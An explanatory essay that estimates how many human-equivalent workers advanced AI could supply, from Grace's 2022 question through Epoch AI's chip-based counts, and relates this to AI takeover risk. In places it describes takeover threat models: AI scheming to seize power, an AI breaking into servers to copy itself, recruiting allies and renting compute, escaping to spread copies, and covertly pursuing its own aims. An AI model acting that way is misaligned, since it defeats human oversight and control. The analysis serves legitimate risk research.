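# How much new cognitive labor advanced AI adds, and why it matters for AI takeover risk

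## The question Katja Grace raised in 2022

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the future and humans lose it. People who study how likely this is have mostly asked how intelligent the systems would be and what goals they would have, and have paid less attention to how much total thinking the systems would do. AI systems that added one percent to the thinking eight billion people already do each year would be in a very different position from systems that multiplied it by a thousand.

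Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pointed to this gap in August 2022. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) goes through the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) and lists the holes she saw in it. She did not think they refuted the argument, and thought other people might already have filled some of them in work she had not read. She considered the risk a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe was "overwhelmingly likely".

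### Thinking that runs on computers

Cognitive labor is useful thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. The number of people limits the human supply. The AI supply depends on compute, which can mean either computing power or the total number of operations performed. The usual unit for total operations is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, and computing power is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

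A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses compute in two stages. Training produces the model by adjusting a huge set of internal numbers until the outputs are good, and inference runs the finished model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and each token takes a roughly predictable number of FLOP for a given model. After training, the owner can run as many copies as the available hardware allows.

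A rough count of AI workers therefore takes two divisions. Dividing the compute available for inference by the compute per token gives the number of tokens that all the copies together can produce. Dividing that by the number of tokens needed to match one full-time person over the same period gives the number of human-equivalent workers. Most of the difficulty is in the second division. For AGI, an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task a human professional can do, "worker" would have roughly its usual meaning. For a model that is good at some jobs and bad at others, the equivalence holds only on the tasks the model can do. Some estimates avoid this problem by instead counting concurrent agents, which are continuously running sessions of a model that carry out tasks by themselves.

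### The basic case

The argument that Grace set out to test concerns systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. It has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about some outcome across varied situations. Such behavior is worth money, and training may produce it even when nobody intends it. There are also "coherence arguments", which roughly hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to iron them out, so that a weakly goal-directed system may become a strongly goal-directed one.
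2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Good goals are hard to specify. Ruinous goals that are useful for a while, such as maximizing a company's revenue, are easy to find. And nobody has a known procedure for giving a powerful system any particular goal at all.
3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems could take control of it from humans.

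AI could take control from humans quickly or gradually. In the first case, AI destroys humanity by designing powerful technology or by scheming, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. In the second, AI systems accumulate power and resources over time, because their greater intelligence makes these easier for them to get than for the average human.

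As Grace words the third step, the systems that take control are a set "of a scale likely to occur". The argument's claim about quantity is in that phrase, and none of the three steps supports it with a number.

### The missing quantity

Grace gave the gap its own entry, titled "Quantity of new cognitive labor is an empirical question, not addressed". She wrote that whether a set of AI systems can take over the world probably depends on how much cognitive labor they represent in total. In her view, they probably can't if all of them together are slightly more capable than the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably can, at least in this century, if together they match a million 21st-century human civilizations.

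Grace compares capability "in some sense", not headcounts. But read as headcounts, her extremes run from one person to about eight million billion, a range of nearly sixteen factors of ten. The basic case does not place advanced AI anywhere in that range. (Holden Karnofsky had published an estimate of a possible AI population that same year.)

The risk depends on more than the total amount of AI labor, since that labor could be plentiful and mostly harmless. Grace asks how much of it would be goal-directed, how much would be highly intelligent, how much would serve the AI systems' own goals instead of the intended ones, and how much would go toward taking over the world. Elsewhere in the post, she gives reasons to think several of these shares could be small.

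Grace suggests that buyers might mostly want AI systems that are not goal-directed, such as the text and image generators GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Agents that carry out long tasks were not yet a common product when she wrote this. Buyers might also prefer what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which reliably make some outcome more likely but do not search for strange new ways of reaching it. She compares these buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

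The share that serves the systems' own goals depends on how far those goals drift from what the trainers intended. Grace thinks the drift could be small if systems learn human values about as well as they learn what faces look like, and large if training produces a system that only pretends to share those values. On the share aimed at takeover, she points out that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal if it took no effort, but it would take an enormous amount. It is a laughable plan for nearly all human goals and may be less laughable for an AI system, but how much less is again a quantitative question. A system that cares only about the next few months, for example, has little reason to try.

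Grace expects AI systems to do most of the world's cognitive labor eventually if people keep building hardware. The time before that matters to her because a long period with only a little advanced AI would "probably prevent an immediate death outcome", and it would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow power grab.

For each gap in her list, Grace sketches a world in which that gap matters. In the world for this gap, advanced AI adds a lot of new cognitive labor, but this is a minuscule fraction of the world's total. Much of it is not goal-directed, and most of the rest goes to the tasks people meant it for. The labor left for scheming is not enough to seize much power quickly. AI labor then grows fast and makes up most cognitive labor after several decades, but by then people have long experience of dealing with AI power grabs.

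The argument depends heavily on the "several decades." If AI labor starts at 2% of human labor and takes thirty years to catch up, it doubles about once every five years. If it doubled every year instead, it would catch up in under six years, leaving much less time to gain experience.

### A worked example

Multiplying the shares makes it easier to see what her scenario does and doesn't rule out. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The table starts from a world with one billion human knowledge workers.

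| Labor | Share | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| All AI labor | 2% of the human billion | 20,000,000 |
| Goal-directed AI labor | half of all AI labor | 10,000,000 |
| Labor serving the AI systems' own goals | a tenth of goal-directed labor | 1,000,000 |
| Labor seeking control | a tenth of labor serving AI goals | 100,000 |

Control-seeking labor comes to 0.01% of human knowledge work, the equivalent of a hundred thousand people. Grace describes a world where the scheming part is too small to matter for a long time, but the percentage alone doesn't show that this labor is too small to grab much power quickly. Elsewhere in the same post, she gives a hundred thousand people as the size of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in several years.

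It also doesn't follow that 100,000 AI workers could take over. The Manhattan Project had a government's money, factories and legal authority. AI systems working against their owners would have to do without most of that or steal it, all while staying hidden. They might also have different goals. But most of the billion human workers aren't guarding against a takeover. If 10,000 people worked full time watching AI systems for this sort of behavior, the scheming AI workers would outnumber them ten to one. That ratio seems more informative than the 0.01% we get by comparing the AI workers with all human workers.

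The table also implicitly assumes that all AI labor is equally able, which leaves out Grace's question about how much of it is highly intelligent, and that the shares could take any value. But if most AI labor came from copies of a single model, and that model sought control, the last two shares could both be close to one, and nearly 10 million of the same 20 million AI workers would be seeking control.

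### Why totals matter more than the cleverest system

The Manhattan Project comes up in Grace's post because of a different item, "Human success isn't from individual intelligence". Grace thinks introductions to AI risk get the source of human power wrong when they say, as they often do, that humans dominate other species because they are smarter, and that anything smarter than humans will therefore dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantage came from the intelligence of everyone who lived in the time between them, because people share their small discoveries and save them up. Bob also lives among far more people, with far better means of coordinating.

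If that is right, we should not expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to outdo what a hundred thousand people achieve together. Grace writes that this expectation is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand". Even with von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took years. This counts against the rapid route to takeover when there are few superhuman systems. It counts much less against it when there are many, and Grace grants that AI systems which are together more capable than a great many people could make great progress. The quantity item therefore matters a great deal to her case, because comparing AI systems with a society requires an estimate of how their combined cognitive labor compares with that society's.

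Her point about societies is only partly reassuring. AI systems can read much of what humanity has written down, and her best guess is that they will be better than humans at using that knowledge and at coordinating. A given amount of AI labor might then be worth more than the same amount of human labor. She also notes an exception in a footnote. If math problems are graded by difficulty, and several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem, then human society as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI that can solve one has surpassed all of humanity on that measure while only slightly surpassing the best individual, so headcount is a poor guide to ability in this kind of work.

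On the gradual route, how much power AI systems gain depends on who is paid for their work. Most people gain power by selling their labor and buying a share of what society produces, and Grace expects AI labor to be sold in the same way. But the proceeds would probably go to the systems' owners. AI systems could then do a large part of the world's thinking without gaining much power, unless they manage to covertly advance some of their own aims through the work.

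### Replies, and the sum of 2023

The best-known gaps in Grace's list drew detailed answers within weeks, but the quantity gap mostly did not. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to her post section by section in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, but did not address the quantity gap, giving no estimate of how much labor AI systems would supply and no threshold for how much would be dangerous.

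This is because, in their version of the argument, people keep building more capable systems to achieve harder and harder things, and at some point those things are harder than disempowering humanity. It then makes little sense to ask whether a particular superhuman system or amount of AI labor would be enough, because sooner or later there will be enough. They also set aside the question of when a catastrophe would happen. Grace could accept nearly all of this, since she too expects AI labor to dominate in the end. Her item is about the time before that and what people could learn in it. Jenner and Treutlein do worry that methods for keeping AI under control might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly and irreversibly. They don't connect this worry to her item, but if it is right, decades of practice on weaker systems would be worth less than she hopes.

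Another reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, does address the idea that AI might remain a small part of the world's cognitive work for a long time, and calls it very unlikely. It argues that AI systems as capable as humans could run much faster than humans, so they would speed up technology, including AI itself. It claims that any model of this feedback loop gives either stagnation or explosion, never slightly faster business as usual. Grace had already answered part of this argument in the next item of her post. She noted that technology has long helped to improve technology and that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, so finding a loop is no evidence that it is fast. Neither the reply nor Grace's post offers a measured growth rate.

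In the 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, Grace turned the chain of shares into a calculation to compare the cognitive labor working toward bad futures with the labor working toward good ones. The calculation needs four inputs: how much new cognitive labor there will be, how much of it AI agents will have, what fraction of their goals involve bad futures, and what fraction of all the labor goes toward good futures.

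She filled in the middle of the sum with guesses, which she said she had more or less made up. Agents are 28% of AI systems and get to use half of their own thinking for their own ends. They also capture 20% of the thinking done by the AI systems that are not agents. Half of the agents' goals are bad. Multiplied out, that is

(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 ≈ 0.14,

which matches the 14% she shows for the share going to bad AI goals. The second term is slightly larger than the first, so on these numbers the agents get as much out of other systems' thinking as out of their own.

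A single average share doesn't show how much the possible worlds differ, so Grace also built a rough model with a range of values for each input. In 27% of the resulting worlds, more cognitive labor went toward bad futures than toward good ones. She lowered this to about 18% for her estimate of the chance of a bad outcome by this path, because AI systems with different bad goals would get in each other's way and money and other resources also matter. She also warned that multiplying a string of guesses can mislead, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

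Grace gave no number for the first input, new cognitive labor, which she had called unaddressed the year before. She wrote on the slide that it would be "A lot more than human cognitive labor, eventually", and then "So let's ignore". That may be fair for a question about the distant future, because if AI labor dwarfs human labor, its exact size hardly affects which side has more. But the size does matter in the early years. In the invented example with 20 million AI workers, 14% is 2.8 million workers serving bad goals, against a billion humans. If AI labor were a thousand times the human total, the same 14% would outnumber the humans 140 to one. Grace returned to the subject in an essay in April 2026, but by then other people had begun trying to estimate the input she had skipped.

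## Estimates from theory, 2022 to 2024

The people who first tried to put a number on the AI workforce all used roughly the count sketched earlier, with its two divisions merged into one:

number of AI workers = available compute ÷ compute needed to run one worker

No AGI existed to measure, so both inputs to these estimates relied on guesses about a future system. Most of the estimates derived the available compute from the compute needed for training, because the computers used to train the first AGI would be free to run it once training ended. Forecasts of training compute also already existed, while outsiders knew much less about how many chips a company would set aside for inference.

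### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes in June 2022, two months before Grace's post. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a 1 followed by thirty zeros) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Then

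10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

So the compute that trained the first human-level system could also run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion. He gave a range of 5 to 10%.

His figure counts copies running for a year each, while later ones count copies running at the same time, so his looks smaller by comparison than it is. If the training run had lasted 100 days, a common length for large models, the same machines could have run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

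Karnofsky chose inputs that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, which was early by the report's standards. He noted that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. Strangely, this method gives a bigger workforce on the first day if AGI is harder to train, because its builder needs more computers to train it.

He treated the 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. Their number might soon reach the billions. He considered a population that large, with human-like skills and a wish to disempower humanity, "a civilization-level problem", even if no single copy is smarter than a person.

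Karnofsky assumed that wish in the post and left for later whether AI systems would have it. He asked readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. In Grace's chain of shares, this means setting every share to one. A reader objected that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful AI systems. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that shared goals seemed reasonably likely if developers built all the systems in very similar ways.

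Another reader asked what would happen if a developer rented its computers and spent 99% of its budget on training. Karnofsky granted that training the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he argued that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. That seems right, and the other estimates based on training compute need the same assumption.

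Karnofsky also considered a world where people deliberately run only a few human-level systems, which is close to the slow scenario that Grace later sketched. He didn't find it much safer, because a single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit human allies, earn money and rent more servers. If he is right, a small AI workforce is reassuring when chips are scarce, but much less so when chips are plentiful and people are choosing to run only a few AIs.

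### Davidson's sum for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from an existing language model instead of the brain. He wanted to know how fast AI could automate cognitive work, including AI research, which he also discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). He estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the computers OpenAI used to train it.

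1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by an outside estimate. Davidson assumed that it lasted 115 days, or about 10 million seconds, so the computers performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
2. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred it from the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, under which the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters, that makes 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives 500 billion parameters.
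3. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so one token costs about 10¹² FLOP.
4. Dividing 3 × 10¹⁸ by 10¹² gives 3 million tokens per second.
5. Davidson allowed 10 tokens per second for one person, a deliberately generous figure for everything that someone writes, says and thinks. That gives 300,000 copies.

The figure of 300,000 counts copies of GPT-4 producing text at a human pace, though GPT-4 could not do the jobs of that many people. Davidson was more interested in how the count would grow. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training compute would then rise a hundredfold and the compute needed to run each copy only tenfold, so the number of copies would rise tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

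OpenAI broke from this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, used prices instead of FLOP to estimate 100 million human-equivalent workers. The estimate is in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected a leading company to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which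 gives about 200 million human-equivalent workers. He halved that number to leave chips free for experiments.

His figure depends heavily on that guess about people. At Davidson's 10 tokens per second, the same trillion tokens an hour would match only 28 million people before the halving. Aschenbrenner called 100 tokens a minute a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and said the exact numbers didn't matter much. A factor of six either way changed little for his argument that AI systems could take over AI research, because a leading lab had only a few hundred human researchers. It matters more in a comparison with the whole human workforce.

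Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the least detail. In an October 2024 essay, he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives at least tens of millions of human-equivalent workers. He said the number of copies matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027, but did not show a calculation. When he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million such people, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

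Amodei did connect the number to takeover. He thought such a country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, which left the question of whether it would. He did not think misaligned AI was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considered it a real risk.

### Five methods and a very wide range

In November 2024, a group taking an AI safety course run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact collected the estimates by Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Amodei for their course project, and added several of their own. They were interested in an "AI coldsnap", their term for a period in which AI reaches roughly human level and stays there for a while. This might happen if governments paused development or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. AI systems would then not be getting much smarter, so their effect on society would depend heavily on how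 many of them there were. Grace hoped people could learn from this kind of period.

Most of their methods required the size of future training runs, which they took from an Epoch AI forecast that the largest feasible run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They assumed that the run would last 100 days, which implies computers performing about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. The forecast allowed for runs of two to nine months. A nine-month run would need little more than a third as many machines, and the counts based on its speed would shrink in proportion.

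The first method, which the group called its least appealing, assumes a fixed ratio between the compute that trains a model and the compute that produces one token. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the ratio was about 900 billion to one. At that ratio, a model trained on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token, and the computers that trained it could run only 7,814 human-equivalent workers. The size of the training run doesn't affect this result, because the compute needed per token grows in proportion to it. So 7,814 is also the number of GPT-3 copies that could run on GPT-3's own training computers, if its training had taken 100 days. With GPT-4's ratio the result is 51,800, or ten times that if only a tenth of GPT-4's parameters are active for each token.

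At the other extreme, Aschenbrenner assumes that a token from a future model costs no more than a token from GPT-4. The group estimated from ChatGPT's user numbers that OpenAI was producing 9 million tokens per second, enough for about 675,000 workers at Davidson's rate. They then multiplied the number of workers by the growth in training compute, about 9,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, and got 6.1 billion workers.

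The third method uses the brain's computing power instead of tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. Dividing the 2030 compute by that figure gives 22 million workers. But Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, and the first AGI might be far less efficient. Karnofsky had used a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, which would give 220 million workers.

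The fourth method starts from the number of chips. The group expected a leading company to have the equivalent of 102 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. They borrowed an estimate that one H100 running GPT-4 can produce 256 tokens per second, then divided it by 100 to get 2.56, because they expected the 2030 model to have 100 times as many parameters. That gives 19.6 million workers at Davidson's rate, or 225 million if matching a person takes only as many tokens per second as an average typist produces.

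This method has an advantage over dividing FLOP by FLOP, which assumes that chips are fully busy. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculated that eight H100s would use under 5% of their arithmetic capacity when running a trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens per second, if the model used every parameter for each token. Serving many users at once wastes less capacity, but dividing FLOP by FLOP will still give too high a count.

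Here are the four results for 2030. The three that use tokens all use Davidson's figure of 10 words per second, or 13.33 tokens per second, for one person's output.

| Method | How running cost behaves | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training-to-inference ratio | grows in proportion to training compute | 7,814 |
| Chip throughput | grows with the square root of training compute | 19.6 million |
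| Brain compute | stays at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker | 22 million |
| Flat cost per token | does not grow | 6.1 billion |

For a single company in a single year, the highest figure from these methods is about 780,000 times the lowest. That is a range of about six orders of magnitude, down from nearly sixteen between Grace's two extremes.

### Why the methods disagree

Most of the gap comes from the middle column. If training compute rises 10,000-fold, the compute available for running the model rises by the same factor, and the change in the workforce depends on how much more compute each token takes. The last column applies this to Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

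| Running cost grows | Cost per token | Number of workers | Starting from 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to training compute | × 10,000 | × 1 | 300,000 |
| with its square root | × 100 | × 100 | 30 million |
| not at all | × 1 | × 10,000 | 3 billion |

The cost of running a model would grow in proportion to training compute only if developers spent all their extra compute on bigger models and none on more training data, which they had not been doing. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model and its data grow together, so the cost grows with the square root of training compute. The cost stays flat only if efficiency gains offset the growth in model size. Aschenbrenner had some evidence that they did. GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

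The rest of the gap comes from the starting points. The fixed-ratio method starts from GPT-3 running on its own training computers. The flat-cost method starts from the output of a popular product four years later, which is 86 times as large. The brain and chip methods give similar results, though they share almost no assumptions about what it takes to run a worker. But this agreement is weak evidence that 20 million is right, because using Karnofsky's brain figure or the typing benchmark would change either estimate by a factor of ten.

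The flat-cost result also looks odd compared with the brain estimate. If 6.1 billion workers ran on the 2030 training computers, each would get about 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a 270th of what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. That might be enough, since nobody knows how efficient the brain is, but then a model that takes about as much compute to run as GPT-4 could do everything a human professional does, at the same speed.

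### Less capable tokens

All four methods assume that AI systems accomplish as much as people do with the same amount of thinking. OpenAI had just released o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it was already clear that using many more tokens could produce better results. A low price per token doesn't make AI labor cheap if each task takes a thousand times as many tokens.

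As a fifth method, the BlueDot group therefore added a factor for "capabilities per token". If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the factor is 0.1 and the workforce should shrink to a tenth. In the formula they printed, the factor multiplies the compute needed per worker, so a less capable model would give a larger workforce. It should multiply the available compute:

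number of AI workers = available compute × capabilities per token ÷ compute needed to run one worker

In their table, the chip method gives 49.5 million workers if people are counted at reading speed, about 5 tokens per second. A factor of 0.1 reduces that to about 5 million, and a factor of 0.0001 reduces it to about 5,000. The group had no measurements to help choose between these factors. A single factor also hides how uneven AI systems' abilities are.

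There is good reason to expect the factor to be low at first. In a 2023 report on how fast AI might advance, Davidson considered an AGI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. The compute used to train it could then run about 3 trillion copies for a year. Davidson thought that developers with this much compute would have reached AGI earlier, by training a smaller model and using far more compute to run it. The first AGIs would then need a lot of compute to run, and there might be fewer of them than human workers. This is a reason to doubt the strange implication of Karnofsky's method that an AGI that is hard to train starts out with an enormous workforce.

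A small first workforce would give people some of the time Grace hoped for, though perhaps not much. If running costs fell tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner's Gemini example suggests, a model that started a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in three years.

The group concluded that the first AGI workforce would probably be somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving results toward the higher end. The average of all their results was 2.8 billion, or 61 million after dropping the ten highest and ten lowest. These averages combine results for different years and from methods that contradict each other, so it's hard to say what they estimate.

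### One developer's computers or the world's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment to the group's assumption that an AGI would run on about as much compute as its developer had used to train it. He expected AGIs to be running on most of the world's compute within months.

His argument is mainly economic. A company whose AGI can do any remote job can turn rented compute into revenue, so it can outbid every other cloud customer and use the profits to rent more. If two companies have AGI, they will bid against each other, but the chips will end up running AGIs whichever company wins. The chips would also end up running AGIs if someone leaked the model onto the internet, or if an AI escaped and spread copies of itself.

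The group had anticipated part of this, arguing that rival companies would compete for the same chips and that a government would keep its AGI on its own secure machines. Byrnes answered that competition between AGI companies doesn't reduce the number of chips running AGIs. He accepted that a government, or a cautious company, might keep its AGI locked up, but expected this to last only a few months.

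He seems to be right about where the compute would go, although contracts and security rules could slow its movement. Karnofsky had said much the same when he called his estimate of several hundred million copies a starting point. The relevant count depends on the threat. If the worry is that copies of one model will act together soon after its release, it is sensible to start with its developer's computers. Grace asked how much cognitive labor AI systems would add in total, and the world's compute is a better measure of that.

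Byrnes suggested dividing the world's total compute, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, his figure for one worker. He added that he didn't expect AGI to be a language model, so this figure may not suit the systems the BlueDot group had in mind. His method also requires an estimate of that total, which Epoch AI's later chip counts would help to supply.

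## Estimates from deployed models and chip supply, 2025 and 2026

The estimates up to 2024 relied on guesses about how much compute a future AGI would need. By 2025, OpenAI, Google and their rivals were selling models that did useful work on a huge scale, and outsiders could estimate how many chips these companies had and how much text their models produced. This made it possible to ask how many people it would take to match today's models on the tasks those models can do, which is a narrower question that doesn't involve AGI.

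### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI tried to answer this for OpenAI in October 2025. It began by estimating how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day, once from hardware and once from usage.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of it, equal to about 480,000 chips, for inference. At realistic efficiency, that many chips perform around 10²⁵ FLOP per day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

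On the usage side, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for developers who use OpenAI's models through its API (the paid interface for other companies' software), for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. Google had reported about 35 trillion for its own models, which suggests that the figure is not wildly wrong.

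The harder step, as before, was to decide how many tokens match one person's working day. Epoch used two conversions:

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens per day | Workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

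The top row treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. The other rows use data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks and times people on the same ones. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so Epoch multiplied by eight.

METR's data help estimate the "capabilities per token" factor, which the BlueDot group could not measure in 2024. If GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens for what a person does with 240,000, the factor is between 0.03 and 0.3. But that holds only for this kind of software work. Epoch pointed out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator uses in thinking, so the factor for translation is well above one. This is why Epoch did not want to rely on either conversion alone.

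Its combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, which is a wide range for one company in one month but much narrower than the 780,000-fold gap between the 2024 methods.

Epoch compared its result with the brain-compute benchmark. If each worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports only about 100,000 workers. Epoch called this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark runs each simulated brain 24 hours a day, while Epoch assumes an eight-hour workday. Using eight-hour days for both raises the benchmark to about 350,000 workers and shrinks the gap to 20-fold. Also using Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s shrinks it to twofold. His 2022 guess seems to have held up fairly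 well, at least for work that GPT-5 can do.

The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do. Even if AI could do every task, 7 million workers would be too few to transform the world economy, but they would be a large addition to a single field such as AI research. Epoch put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so a company could outnumber all of them by assigning a small part of its AI workforce to AI research.

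### A check from prices

Prices give a rough check on these numbers and a way to extend them from one company to the world. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Casey Milkweed started from an earlier METR study, in which $80 of AI use at API prices matched about 13 hours of human work. That is about $6 per hour of work, or half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so one H100 could do the work of two experts. Epoch had estimated the world's stock of Nvidia chips at about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran AI models, they could do the work of 8 million people. Milkweed compared this with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide and concluded that AI could add only about 1% to their labor.

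That comparison somewhat understates the labor the chips could supply. A machine that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so the machine supplies as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. On that basis, the 8 million become 34 million and the share rises to about 3%, which is still small.

At Milkweed's rate, OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips would supply about 2.9 million eight-hour days of work every day. This is near the bottom of the range that Epoch estimated from software tasks, but the agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates depend on METR's tasks.

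*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026), an article on a personal website, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital workers, or about 0.7% of human labor. But AI systems write code and documents so quickly that 6.8 million of them might match the output of 68 to 680 million people on those tasks. On tasks that involve clicking through menus in desktop software, they are no faster than people and may be slower. The same chips could therefore supply anything from under 1% to over half of human labor, depending on the task.

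### Counting agents from memory chips

The most ambitious count came in October 2026, when Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. He did not need to know what any company planned to buy. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a type of fast memory that only a few firms make, and its supply limits how many AI chips anyone can build. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the calculation:

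1. Take the projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for the three years.
2. Work out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or equivalents, this memory could supply.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.

The estimate was about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents for the best models available, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, it was 1.9 billion. Li then converted agents into full-time employees at the same ratio of 4.2 to one. The table compares the results with the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States and a world labor force of roughly 3.5 billion people.

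| Agents | Running at once | Full-time workers with the same hours | Compared with US knowledge workers | Compared with the world labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, low estimate | 30 million | 140 million | 1.4 times | 4% |
| Best models, high estimate | 170 million | 700 million | 7 times | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 80 times | 2.3 times |

(The low estimate doesn't multiply out exactly because Epoch rounded the number of agents.)

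The number of agents that the chips can run depends heavily on the model. They could run 30 to 60 million agents with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is at the compute-intensive end, and at least thirty times as many copies of the DeepSeek model. The 2024 estimates differed over how much compute it takes to run a model. That is now partly a choice for the chips' owners, who can run a very large number of mediocre workers or a smaller number of good ones.

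These are counts of hours, not of work done. An agent might finish a person's full day of work in ten minutes, or run all night and produce nothing useful. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of agents' work varies. The count is also based on the assumption that every agent runs around the clock and every chip runs agents.

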